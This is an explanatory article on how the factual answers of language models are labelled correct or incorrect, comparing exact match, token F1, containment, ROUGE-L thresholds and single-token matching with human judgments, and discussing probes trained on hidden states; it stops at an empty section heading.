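# Evaluating factual correctness of language model answers using answer-token matching and internal representations

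## Background: reference answers, tokens and hidden states

Language models sometimes answer factual questions incorrectly. To measure how often, researchers ask a model a set of questions and compare each response with an answer they already have, called the *reference answer* (many papers say "gold answer"). The verdict on each response, correct or incorrect, is its *correctness label*. A test can have thousands of questions, so a program usually assigns the labels, most often by checking whether the response contains the reference answer as a string of characters.

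*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) illustrates the task with the question "What is the capital of Connecticut?", the reference answer "Hartford" and the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The response is correct, but a program can't confirm this by testing whether it equals the reference answer, because it contains other words too. The tokens that state the answer, here "Hartford", are called the *answer tokens*. Replacing them with "New Haven" would make the response incorrect, even with the rest of the sentence unchanged.

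A *hallucination*, in the narrow sense, is an incorrect answer stated as fact. Orgad and colleagues use the word more broadly for any error a model makes, including biased or illogical answers.

Researchers who study what goes on inside a model also need correctness labels. They use the labels as targets when training small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal numbers whether its response is correct.

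### Tokens and output probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows how a model can answer questions this way. In its example, the input asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:" to signal that an answer should follow. "Charles" should then get a high probability. Once "Charles" is added to the input, the model computes new probabilities, and "Darwin" should get the highest.

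The probability of a whole answer *a* with tokens a₁ to aₙ is the product of these steps:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

Here q is the question plus any instructions. Every factor is at most 1, so long answers tend to get low products even when they are right. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore also computes a length-normalised version, the *n*-th root of the product.

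### Layers and hidden states

The model computes those probabilities from the input through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this computation as a running sum. The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each layer then adds to that vector twice. Its attention part adds information from the vectors at the same and earlier positions, and its feed-forward part adds a result computed from the vector at that position alone. The vector for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. Papers also call it an activation, a representation or a residual-stream state.

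*Gaperon*, a model with the widely used LLaMA design, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). If the Connecticut response were twelve tokens long, such a model would produce 384 hidden states for it, or about 1.6 million numbers.

The model multiplies the last layer's vector by a matrix (the "unembedding") to get one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by exponentiating each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

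Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden state does not depend on what comes after. In the example, the model uses the hidden state at "is" to compute the probability of "Hartford", before "Hartford" is part of the input. The hidden state at "Hartford", one position later, can reflect both the question and the chosen answer. The hidden state at the last token of the question is the same whichever answer follows, so a classifier given only that vector may learn which questions the model tends to get right, but it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

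Reading a model's hidden states requires access to its weights, so Orgad et al. and Gekhman et al. used downloadable models (versions of Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2). These have seven to nine billion parameters, which is small compared with the strongest current systems.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

A decoding method turns the model's token probabilities into text. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step, so the same input always gives the same response. *Sampling* draws each token at random according to its probability, so the response can differ between runs.

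Suppose that after "The capital of Connecticut is" a model gives 0.40 to "New", 0.35 to "Hartford" and 0.25 to "Bridgeport", and that after "New" it gives 0.6 to "Haven" and 0.4 to "London". Greedy decoding picks "New", then "Haven", and the response is wrong. Yet "New Haven" has a probability of 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24, below Hartford's 0.35. Gekhman and colleagues warn about such cases, in which locally best choices lead to an incorrect answer although the model gives a correct one a higher likelihood. Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling but not the model's own mistakes, although *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes the risk of incorrect or nonsensical output as a problem of sampling that greedy decoding does not have.

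Temperature, written *T*, controls how random sampling is. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay the same. The three first tokens in the example have probabilities of 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18 at *T* = 0.5, and 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29 at *T* = 2. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), temperatures near zero approach greedy decoding, but at any positive temperature even the least likely token can be chosen. Temperature changes how decoding samples from the distribution but not the model's knowledge (*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

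The decoding method affects what can be inferred from a label. With the probabilities above, the greedy response is labelled "incorrect", but on average 35 of every 100 samples at temperature 1 would begin with "Hartford". The label applies to one response and is a rough guide to what the model has stored. Orgad and colleagues use greedy responses for their main experiments and draw 30 samples per question at temperature 1 to study how errors vary. Gekhman and colleagues take one greedy answer and 1,000 samples for each question.

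### Closed-book questions and the datasets that supply them

To learn what a model has stored, researchers ask it questions without giving it any documents or a search tool. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named this set-up *closed-book question answering*, by analogy with an exam that students sit without their notes. They found that larger models did better. On TriviaQA's development questions, the T5 model with 220 million parameters scored 23.8% and the one with 11 billion scored 42.3%. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports the same trend for a newer family of small models, and also that they all improved sharply when given a passage containing the answer.

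Three datasets come up again and again:

- **TriviaQA**, by Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, has 95,956 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Where the answer is a Wikipedia entity, the aliases in Wikipedia count as correct too.
- **Natural Questions** consists of real queries to Google Search. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, made the version now known as **NQ-Open** by dropping the accompanying documents and keeping only questions with answers of at most five tokens. It has 3,610 test questions, among them what the "zip" in "zip code" stands for.
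- **EntityQuestions**, by Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, turns facts from the database Wikidata into questions through templates for 24 relations, with up to 1,000 facts per relation in the evaluation set. One template is "What is the capital of [E]?", which the Connecticut question fits.

Lists of reference answers differ in how much variation they accept. TriviaQA's aliases cover many alternative names, but its numerical and free-text answers each have a single accepted form. Some EntityQuestions relations have several correct answers, or answers that are easy to guess. Gekhman and colleagues kept only four relations (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author) to avoid both problems.

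All three datasets also began as tests for systems that find or read documents. These systems often copy their answers from a text, so their wording has a fair chance of matching the reference answer. A closed-book model chooses its own wording, so its correct answers are more likely to be marked wrong. Roberts and colleagues suspected this was happening to their model, so they checked 150 responses that automatic scoring had marked wrong and found that only 62% actually were. Some of the others phrased the right answer differently or gave a correct answer missing from the list, and the rest were responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or article they referred to.

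### Precision, recall and AUROC

The rule that assigns labels and the detector that tries to predict them need separate evaluation. The table gives five made-up cases. The detector's score could be an output probability or a probe's output, and a higher score means "more likely correct".

| Capital of | Reference answer | Answer in the response | Detector's score | Label from string matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
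| Connecticut | Hartford | Hartford | 0.9 | correct |
| Minnesota | Saint Paul | St. Paul | 0.7 | incorrect |
| Ohio | Columbus | Columbus | 0.6 | correct |
| Florida | Tallahassee | Miami | 0.4 | incorrect |
| Nevada | Carson City | Las Vegas | 0.2 | incorrect |

*Precision* is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct responses that are accepted. The string match accepts Hartford and Columbus, which are both correct, so its precision is 2/2, or 1. It misses a third correct response, since "St. Paul" is the same city as "Saint Paul", so its recall is 2/3.

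A detector's precision and recall both depend on the cut-off score. Assuming the labels in the table are correct, a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 accepts the top three responses, giving a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1. With a cut-off of 0.8, it accepts only Hartford, giving a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a cut-off. The curve plots the share of correct responses accepted against the share of incorrect ones accepted, for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a random correct response scores above a random incorrect one, with ties counting half, so one can compute it by counting pairs. Two correct and three incorrect responses make 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. Hartford, at 0.9, scores above all three incorrect responses. Columbus, at 0.6, scores above Miami and Las Vegas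 but not St. Paul. The detector therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Orgad and colleagues form pairs from responses pooled across questions, as in the table, so a detector can do well partly by telling easy questions from hard ones. Gekhman and colleagues compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question and then average over questions, so this ability doesn't help. They must discard the roughly 8% of questions where every sampled answer is correct, because those questions have no incorrect answer to pair with a correct one.

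### The two uses of a correctness label

The labels are used to report a model's accuracy, which is the share of responses labeled "correct", and to train and test a probe. A linear probe takes the hidden state of one token at one layer, multiplies each number in it by a weight, and converts the sum into a probability that the response is correct. Training picks the weights that best reproduce the labels on one set of responses and leaves the language model unchanged. Testing compares the probe's output with the labels on another set.

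In Orgad and colleagues' experiments, each data point consists of a question, the model's response and a correctness label. They excluded refusals. For most datasets, they count a response as correct if the reference answer appears in it before any competing wrong answer. They checked the results by hand and found this rule accurate in almost all cases. The exception was a version of Natural Questions that supplies the relevant documents, where the rule marked correct responses as wrong, so they had a language model judge correctness instead. Gekhman and colleagues used a language model judge throughout, because string matching can mislabel paraphrases and answers that are more or less specific than the reference.

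An error in the label affects both uses. With the labels in the table, the model's accuracy is 2 out of 5. Correcting the label for St. Paul raises it to 3 out of 5. The detector's AUROC also changes, although its scores do not. The three correct and two incorrect responses still form six pairs, and the detector ranks all six correctly, so its AUROC is 1. Its AUROC was lower before only because the string match had mislabeled "St. Paul". If the same label had been in a probe's training data, it would have pushed the weights towards a low score for "St. Paul", a correct answer.

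## Rules for matching answer strings

A program's matching rule determines whether it accepts "St. Paul" for "Saint Paul". Most matching rules come from older tasks. Exact match and token F1 come from reading comprehension, in which a system reads a passage and answers questions about it. ROUGE-L comes from scoring automatic summaries.

String comparison suited reading comprehension because the reference answers came from the same text as the systems' answers. For *SQuAD* (2016), a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, crowdworkers selected the shortest stretch of a paragraph that answered the question. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* that researchers then applied the same scores to questions that come without a passage. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024) surveys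 such datasets and lists ten with short factual questions, six of which use both exact match and F1. One exception is MS MARCO, where human editors wrote the answers in their own words. It uses ROUGE-L and BLEU-1, another measure of word overlap.

### Normalisation and exact match

The official SQuAD scoring script, which Hugging Face hosts, first *normalises* the response and the reference answer to remove differences that shouldn't count. It does this in four steps:

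1. Change all letters to lower case.
2. Delete punctuation marks.
3. Remove "a", "an" and "the" where they stand as separate words.
4. Reduce every run of spaces to a single space.

"The Hartford." becomes "hartford". Exact match then compares the normalised response N(r) with each normalised reference answer N(g) in the list G:

EM(r, G) = 1 if N(r) = N(g) for at least one g in G, otherwise 0

A model's exact-match score is the percentage of its responses that get a 1.

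Normalisation can cause false mismatches and false matches. The script deletes a hyphen without leaving a space, so "s-block" becomes "sblock" and fails to match "s block", a mismatch that Kamalloo and colleagues cite. It also removes the "A" from "Vitamin A" as if it were an article, so "vitamin" counts as an exact match. Normalisation does not handle synonyms, abbreviations or number words. *Quasar* (2017), which applied much the same steps to trivia questions, reports that human testers lost credit for typing "0" where the reference answer was "zero".

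### Token F1

Even people's answers often fail exact match. To estimate human performance, *SQuAD* treated one person's answer to each question as the response and other people's answers as the references. The responses exactly matched a reference 77.0% of the time. Most mismatches occurred because one answer included inessential words that the other left out, as with "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough".

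Token F1 gives partial credit in such cases. Its "tokens" are the words left after normalisation, not the tokens of a language model, and their order is irrelevant. If the response and the reference answer have *s* words in common, then:

P = s / (words in the response)

R = s / (words in the reference answer)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the response is "monsoon trough" and the reference answer is the longer phrase, normalisation removes "the" and leaves four words in the reference. Both words of the response are among them, so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.67. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both strings, so "Hartford Hartford" gets a precision of 1/2 against "Hartford".

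When a question has several reference answers, the script computes F1 against each and keeps the highest score. "St. Paul" scores 0.5 against "Saint Paul", but it scores 1 if the list also contains "St. Paul". The script then averages the highest scores over all questions. Humans scored 86.8% on SQuAD by this measure.

A researcher who wants to label each answer correct or incorrect, rather than report an average score, has to choose a cut-off, and no cut-off works well for short names. If a question asks for the capital of Nevada, the wrong answer "Virginia City" scores 0.5 against "Carson City". The correct answer "St. Paul" also scores 0.5 against "Saint Paul", so any cut-off that accepts it also accepts "Virginia City".

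### Containment, order and regular expressions

Closed-book models often answer in whole sentences. Kamalloo and colleagues give the example "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", where the reference answer is "1995". Exact match rejects this response, but *containment match* accepts it because N(g) only has to appear somewhere in N(r).

A program can search the response for the reference answer as a run of characters or as a run of whole words. A character search wrongly finds "Niger" in "Nigeria". A word search avoids that error but misses "Hartford" in "Hartford's", because normalisation turns the latter into "hartfords". Both searches reject a correct response that is shorter than the reference answer, such as "Gospel of Luke" when the reference is "in the Gospel of Luke".

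The larger weakness is that containment doesn't depend on the rest of the response. If the correct answer is Hartford, it accepts "Hartford, New Haven or Bridgeport", which doesn't choose one answer, and even a response that mentions Hartford only to rule it out.

The order rule of Orgad and colleagues also requires the reference answer to come before any competing wrong answer. If the reference answer is "Hartford" and "New Haven" is on the list of wrong answers, the rule rejects "New Haven, not Hartford", which containment accepts. The rule works best where the possible answers are few and known in advance. In their Winobias data, each sentence mentions two professions and the model has to identify which one a pronoun refers to, so the other profession is the only wrong answer. Trivia questions have no such short list, so the order rule does no more than containment there unless someone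 supplies the wrong answers.

The order rule also assumes that a model gives its final answer first, so it fails when a response rejects a competing answer before giving the final one, as in "Not New Haven but Hartford".

*Regular expressions* describe a whole family of acceptable strings in one pattern. The pattern `(saint|st\.?) paul` covers "saint paul", "st. paul" and "st paul", and `s[- ]?block` covers "s-block", "s block" and "sblock". CuratedTREC, a dataset built from the question-answering contests of the Text Retrieval Conference around 2000, gives its reference answers as regular expressions. Kamalloo and colleagues found that many exact-match failures involve shallow wording differences that patterns can capture, but that pattern matching is still too strict. Someone has to foresee each variant and write it into the pattern. If the program looks for the pattern anywhere in the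 response, it accepts a response that negates the answer, as containment does.

### ROUGE-L and the 0.3 threshold

Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced a family of scores that compare a machine-written summary with summaries by people. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, or LCS, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Other words may come in between. For a reference X of *m* words and a response Y of *n* words:

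R = LCS(X, Y) / m

P = LCS(X, Y) / n

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

The number β sets the weight of recall against precision. With β = 1 the formula has the same form as F1.

Lin illustrates why word order matters with the reference "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" shares three words with the reference in the same order and scores 3/4, while "the gunman kill police" shares only "the gunman" in order and scores 2/4. Token F1 gives both sentences the same score, although they report opposite events.

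In the summarisation contests that Lin describes, β was so large that only recall counted, so a long response that included the reference answer would not have been penalised for its length. Question-answering studies commonly use the balanced version, which penalises length. They also need a threshold ROUGE-L score above which a response counts as correct. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), a study of how to measure a model's uncertainty about its answers, set this threshold at 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of methods for detecting hallucinations, uses the same threshold so that its results can be compared with earlier ones.

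A little algebra shows what the threshold demands. Suppose a response of *n* words contains all *k* words of the reference answer in order. Then R = 1 and P = k/n, and the balanced score is:

ROUGE-L = 2k / (n + k)

This is above 0.3 only if *n* is less than about 5.67 times *k*. The response can therefore have at most five words if the reference answer has one word, and at most eleven if it has two.

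The rule rejects "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", which has six words and scores 2/7, or 0.29. It accepts "The capital of Minnesota is Saint Paul", which scores 4/9, or 0.44. Both sentences are correct and have the same form, but the second passes because the city's name has two words. The rule can also accept wrong answers, such as "Virginia City", which scores 0.5 when the correct answer is "Carson City".

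### One question under every rule

The response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" has nine words, or seven after normalisation removes "The" and "an". The normalised response isn't equal to the reference answer "hartford", so exact match gives 0. It contains "hartford", so containment and a regular expression that searches for that word both give 1. For token F1, P = 1/7 and R = 1, which gives 0.25. ROUGE-L is usually calculated with the articles kept, so P = 1/9 and R = 1, which gives 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, ROUGE-L therefore marks this correct answer as wrong, and would do so even without the articles, when the score would be 0.25.

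"Not Hartford but New Haven" has five words and no articles. It scores 2/6, or 0.33, on both token F1 and ROUGE-L. The table adds three more responses. In it, "New Haven" is assumed to be on the order rule's list of wrong answers.

| Response | Actually | Exact match | Containment | Order rule | Token F1 | ROUGE-L above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford | correct | accepts | accepts | accepts | 1 | accepts (1) |
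| The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city | correct | rejects | accepts | accepts | 0.25 | rejects (0.2) |
| Not New Haven but Hartford | correct | rejects | accepts | rejects | 0.33 | accepts (0.33) |
| Not Hartford but New Haven | incorrect | rejects | accepts | accepts | 0.33 | accepts (0.33) |
| New Haven | incorrect | rejects | rejects | rejects | 0 | rejects (0) |

Only exact match rejects the sentence denying that the answer is Hartford, and only because it rejects every full sentence here. Changing the ROUGE-L threshold wouldn't help, because the wrong answer scores 0.33 and the correct sentence scores 0.2. Any threshold low enough to accept the correct sentence would also accept the wrong answer.

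### Next-token matching in fill-in-the-blank tests

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) describes LAMA, a test that checks a single predicted token instead of free text. Each fact in LAMA has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For most facts, a template for the relation produces a sentence with the object missing, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of filling the blank, and the test ranks the tokens by probability. *Precision at k*, or P@k, is 1 if the reference token is among the top *k* and 0 otherwise, so P@1 is equivalent to exact match on one token.

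BERT, the strongest model in the study, uses the words on both sides of a blank to fill it in. *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) explains that left-to-right models can only predict the next token, so LAMA tests them only on sentences that end with the blank.

LAMA leaves out every fact whose object takes more than one token, so "Saint Paul" and "Carson City" can't be answers. Petroni and colleagues argue that generating several tokens adds settings, such as how many candidate answers the decoder keeps and how it corrects for length, that would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. They dropped two of the five relations in one of their sources because most of the objects in those relations had several tokens. To compare models with different vocabularies fairly, they also had each model rank only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the models shared.

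The selection of facts therefore depends on the model's vocabulary. When *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) extended the test to RoBERTa, it dropped about 15% of the questions because RoBERTa's vocabulary lacked the answers, and the scores were no longer directly comparable with BERT's. The selection probably also favours easy facts, because vocabularies tend to give frequent words their own token, and Petroni and colleagues found that BERT did better on objects that its training text mentioned more often. Scores can also be too low, because models miss some facts with one template that they get right with another. For this reason, Petroni and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge.

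Matching is strict even for one-token answers, so a variant spelling or a plural counts as a failure at P@1. When completing a sentence about Gordon Scholes's political party, BERT ranked "Labour" first and the reference answer, "Labor", fifth. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", it ranked "dogs" first and the reference answer, "dog", third.

Some blanks have several correct answers. LAMA removes the other correct answers from the ranking, but only if its data lists them. For "Birds have ___", BERT ranked "wings" first, but the reference answer was "feathers", so BERT got no credit. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) criticises LAMA's scoring for this reason, noting that birds also have legs and eyes.

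A match can also come from guessing. On T-REx, the largest of LAMA's sources, a baseline that always gives the most frequent object for each relation scores 22.0% at P@1, compared with 32.3% for the larger version of BERT. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) cites further evidence that BERT can get answers from surface cues in the wording.

Some later studies of generative models also check only one generated token, according to Orgad and colleagues. When an answer has several tokens, this can mark a wrong answer as correct. For example, if "New" is a separate token, it matches both "New Haven" and "New London". Checking one token can also mark a correct answer as wrong, because a model may continue "The capital of Connecticut is" with "the city of Hartford".

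### Making answers easier to match

Researchers can change the responses instead of the matching rule. An answer-only prompt asks for only the name. A *few-shot prompt* shows the format through examples. *Semantic Uncertainty* put ten trivia questions with bare answers, such as "The Full Monty" and "Crawford", before each new question. The model sometimes continued the pattern by writing another question after its answer, so the researchers cut off the output at strings such as "Question:". Otherwise, exact match would have rejected correct answers because of the extra text.

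Answer format alone can change scores substantially. Kamalloo and colleagues tested InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, on 301 questions from NQ-Open. Its exact-match score was 12.6% without examples in the prompt and 33.9% with 64, although human judges found a much smaller difference. *The Illusion of Progress* also warns that some of the apparent improvement in hallucination detectors with few-shot prompts may come from answers that look more like the reference answers.

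Requiring short answers also makes a test less like ordinary use, so Orgad and colleagues let models answer freely on nearly all their datasets and dealt with the longer responses afterwards. The exception was classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where they included one example in the prompt because without it they sometimes couldn't tell, even by reading the response, whether the model had answered correctly.

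Alias lists extend the set of reference answers without changing the response. TriviaQA has an average of 16 aliases for each answer entity, according to *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades* (2017). In *What's in a Name?* (2021), Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber collected more aliases from knowledge bases, which are databases of facts about named things. The extra aliases raised exact-match scores on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD, and a human check supported the validity of the additions. The method helps less with numbers and common phrases because, as Kamalloo and colleagues note, knowledge bases seldom have entries for them.

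When a rule scores an answer by its best match, lengthening the list of accepted answers can never lower the score, so it can't correct a wrong acceptance and may add new ones. For example, suppose the list for "United States" includes "US", which normalisation turns into "us". A rule that looks for "us" as a whole word accepts "Historians tell us it was France", and a rule that looks for those characters anywhere accepts "Russia".

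### Why researchers still match strings

The most obvious reason to score answers automatically is that it saves labor. Lin cites an estimate that even simple manual scoring for one large summarisation contest would take more than 3,000 hours. The SQuAD scoring script is a few dozen lines of Python, and an ordinary laptop can run it on thousands of responses.

String matching is also reproducible. Two groups that run the same script on the same responses get the same labels, whereas a language model used as a grader can change or disappear when its provider updates it. Anyone can also check why a match failed. For example, "St. Paul" doesn't match "Saint Paul" because "st" and "saint" are different strings, and a researcher who thinks the answer should count can add an alias and rerun the script.

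*Quasar* also argues that comparisons between systems may still be meaningful even when the scores are far from perfect. This is reasonable if the systems phrase their answers similarly, because mismatches then lower their scores by about the same amount. The argument is much weaker when one model answers in single words and another in paragraphs.

Reproducing a score also requires knowing the exact rule, including the normalisation, the threshold and the list of aliases. *Semantic Uncertainty* applied several rules to answers from a single 30-billion-parameter model. On TriviaQA, the model's accuracy was 50.6% with ROUGE-L above 0.3, 45.6% with ROUGE-L above 0.5 and 39.4% with exact match. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage and the reference answers vary more in length, the range was wider, from 82.4% with the 0.3 threshold to 64.6% with exact match.

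## How often string matching misjudges short answers

When two matching rules give different accuracies for the same responses, someone has to read the responses to find out which figure is closer to the truth. Researchers who have done this mostly agree that string matching rarely accepts a wrong answer but often rejects a correct one. The rate of these false rejections depends largely on how a model words its answers.

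### Exact match against human judges

In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues drew 301 questions at random from the NQ-Open test set and collected answers from twelve systems, using models that are now old. Ten of the systems searched Wikipedia and answered from the passages they found. The other two were InstructGPT answering closed-book, once without examples in the prompt and once with 64. Together, the systems gave 1,490 distinct answers.

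Two of the researchers judged every answer. They could use a search engine and didn't know which system had given an answer or whether it was a reference answer. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), mostly because a question was ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date. A third person helped settle these disagreements. The team then added the accepted answers to the reference lists and scored the systems again. The table shows six of the twelve systems.

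| System | Exact match | Human judges | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 58.8 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 41.9 |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 12.9 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 73.1% | 22.3 |
| EviGen | 51.8% | 67.1% | 15.3 |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 19.9 |

All twelve systems gained, by 24 points on average. InstructGPT without examples tended to write long statements with extra information, and exact match rejected more than four out of five of its correct answers. InstructGPT with examples moved from second-to-last place to first.

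Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of systems that the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Of the 66 pairs among the twelve systems, exact match and the human judges order 39 the same way and 24 the opposite way, with three ties, so tau is 15/66, or 0.23. Token F1 agrees with the judges a little better, with a tau of 0.37.

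### What exact match rejects

The judges accepted 493 answers that matched no reference answer. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted these by the reason for the mismatch.

| Reason | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent wording | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| List question | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" is missing from the accepted examples of a US government monopoly |
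| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for the date the US flag got its 50th star |
| Ambiguous question or wrong reference answer | 14% | The reference gives "K'iche" as Mexico's largest ethnic group, but the correct answer is "Mestizos" |

Many of the wording differences are slight. Answers with a few words more or less than the reference, such as "ordinary citizens" and "citizens", make up 11.4% of the 493. Full sentences that contain the reference answer are another 10.1%, and variant names 9.3%. Any rule that counts shared words would miss other matches, such as "Typically, no" and "not required in all jurisdictions", which the judges considered equivalent although they have no word in common. The researchers also have a category for numbers that agree exactly or nearly, such as "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees", but very few of the 493 can belong to it,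 because the shares in the table already add up to almost 100%.

String matching can misjudge answers to list questions because the reference list is often incomplete. For a question about strict nature reserves in the Philippines, the list has six places and leaves out others. Questions with two parts also count as list questions. For a question about when the Canadian Pacific Railway was started and finished, the answer "Started in 1881 and finished in 1885" doesn't match the reference "between 1881 and 1885". The right answer to an ambiguous question can also change over time, as with the date of the next episode of the series *iZombie*.

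About a third of the rejections are therefore due to the question or the reference list rather than to string matching. A rule that recognised every paraphrase would still reject the Postal Service as an answer, and an LLM grader that relies on the list may do the same.

Reference answers also go out of date. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) cites an estimate that 24–64% of the time-sensitive items in popular factual datasets have outdated reference answers. The answers in its own dataset are lists of three to ten items from Wikipedia tables, and the questions either specify a period or concern facts that can't change. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran audited 481 of these reference answers and found errors in eight.

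Exact match fails on questions whose answer is a list, even when the reference list is complete and correct. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran describe a response that has "NE Patriots" for "New England Patriots", lists the items in a different order and includes one invented item. Exact match rejects the whole response, and ROUGE gives it a single overlap score that doesn't show which item is invented. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran instead split both lists into items, pair each response item with the most similar reference item without using any item twice, and judge each pair separately. Invented and missing items then count as separate errors.

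### Containment and patterns

Containment does not penalize answers for being full sentences. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a larger scale, with 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. The researchers used exact match for DPR + FiD, a system that searches Wikipedia and answers briefly, and containment for four language models that write longer responses. They first removed questions whose answers change over time and reference answers with severe errors. Their judges followed the remaining reference answers even when they were factually wrong, so most of the gap in the table comes from the matching rule rather than the references.

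| System | Natural Questions: string match | Human judges | TriviaQA: string match | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 78.4% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9% | 73.0% | 76.7% | 84.5% |
| DPR + FiD | 59.2% | 68.9% | 73.5% | 81.5% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 61.8% | 78.8% | 82.1% | 90.2% |
| Bing Chat | 65.4% | 79.9% | 81.6% | 89.6% |

For the four language models, containment accepted 76% to 80% of correct responses on Natural Questions and about 90% on TriviaQA, where longer alias lists probably help. These rates are far better than exact match achieved on InstructGPT's sentences. But across all five systems, string matching rejected about one in five correct responses on Natural Questions.

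Wang and colleagues also sorted 100 errors per system by hand. For ChatGPT-4, 60 were paraphrases, and 12 arranged the same content differently, such as "September 8, 2010" for "8 September 2010". For DPR + FiD, the most common type was an answer that gave only part of the reference (48 of 100), such as "Leonardo" for "Leonardo da Vinci".

Regular expressions can anticipate some of these variants. Kamalloo and colleagues tested them on 444 questions from CuratedTREC, using seven of their twelve systems and new human judgments of 1,872 answers. Pattern matching gave scores that were 9.9 points too low on average, but it ranked the systems in the same order as the human judges did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. The dataset's makers had also removed ambiguous and outdated questions, which could also help explain the better result. Under pattern matching, a system built for the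 2002 question-answering contest scored 88.1% and beat every newer model, but both versions of InstructGPT overtook it under human judgment.

### Exact match on bare names

Exact match should do best when a model replies with only a name. Gekhman and colleagues told their models to reply this way, and chose relations with a single, unambiguous answer. They measured exact match while checking the LLM grader used for their labels. Its recall was 18.6% for manufacturers, 19.5% for spouses, 35.0% for authors and 39.6% for record labels. Exact match had 100% precision for all four relations only because they counted every exact match as correct without checking.

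The figure for spouses comes from three groups of answers:

1. 669 answers matched the reference exactly.
2. The grader accepted another 2,887. The researchers read 135 of these and found 129 correct, or 95.5%, which suggests that about 2,757 of the whole group are correct.
3. The grader rejected 311,324. The researchers read 135 of these and found none correct, so they estimated that the group contains no correct answers.

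This gives about 3,426 correct answers, and 669/3,426 is 19.5%.

The third step is the least certain, because 135 answers are a tiny sample of 311,324. If only 1% of the rejected answers were correct, there would be about 3,100 more correct answers, and exact match's recall would fall to around 10%.

The 19.5% figure may also be too low for ordinary use. The three models each answered between 400 and 445 test questions about spouses, with 1,000 samples per question, for a total of roughly 1.27 million answers. The three groups add up to only 314,880, so repeated answers seem to count once. A common wording then has the same weight as a rare variant, although a model gives the common wording far more often. With a single response per question, exact match would probably recognise a larger share of the correct answers.

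The problem barely shows in the accuracy figures. Exact match labeled 99.1% of the spouse answers correctly, but nearly all the answers were wrong, so a rule that rejected every answer would reach 98.9%.

Low recall matters less when a researcher needs only some of the correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues used exact match to find training questions that a model had answered correctly, so they did not have to run the grader on a large dataset. Missing some correct answers made the pool of questions smaller. The method also favours questions where the model uses the reference's wording.

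### Answers at different levels of detail

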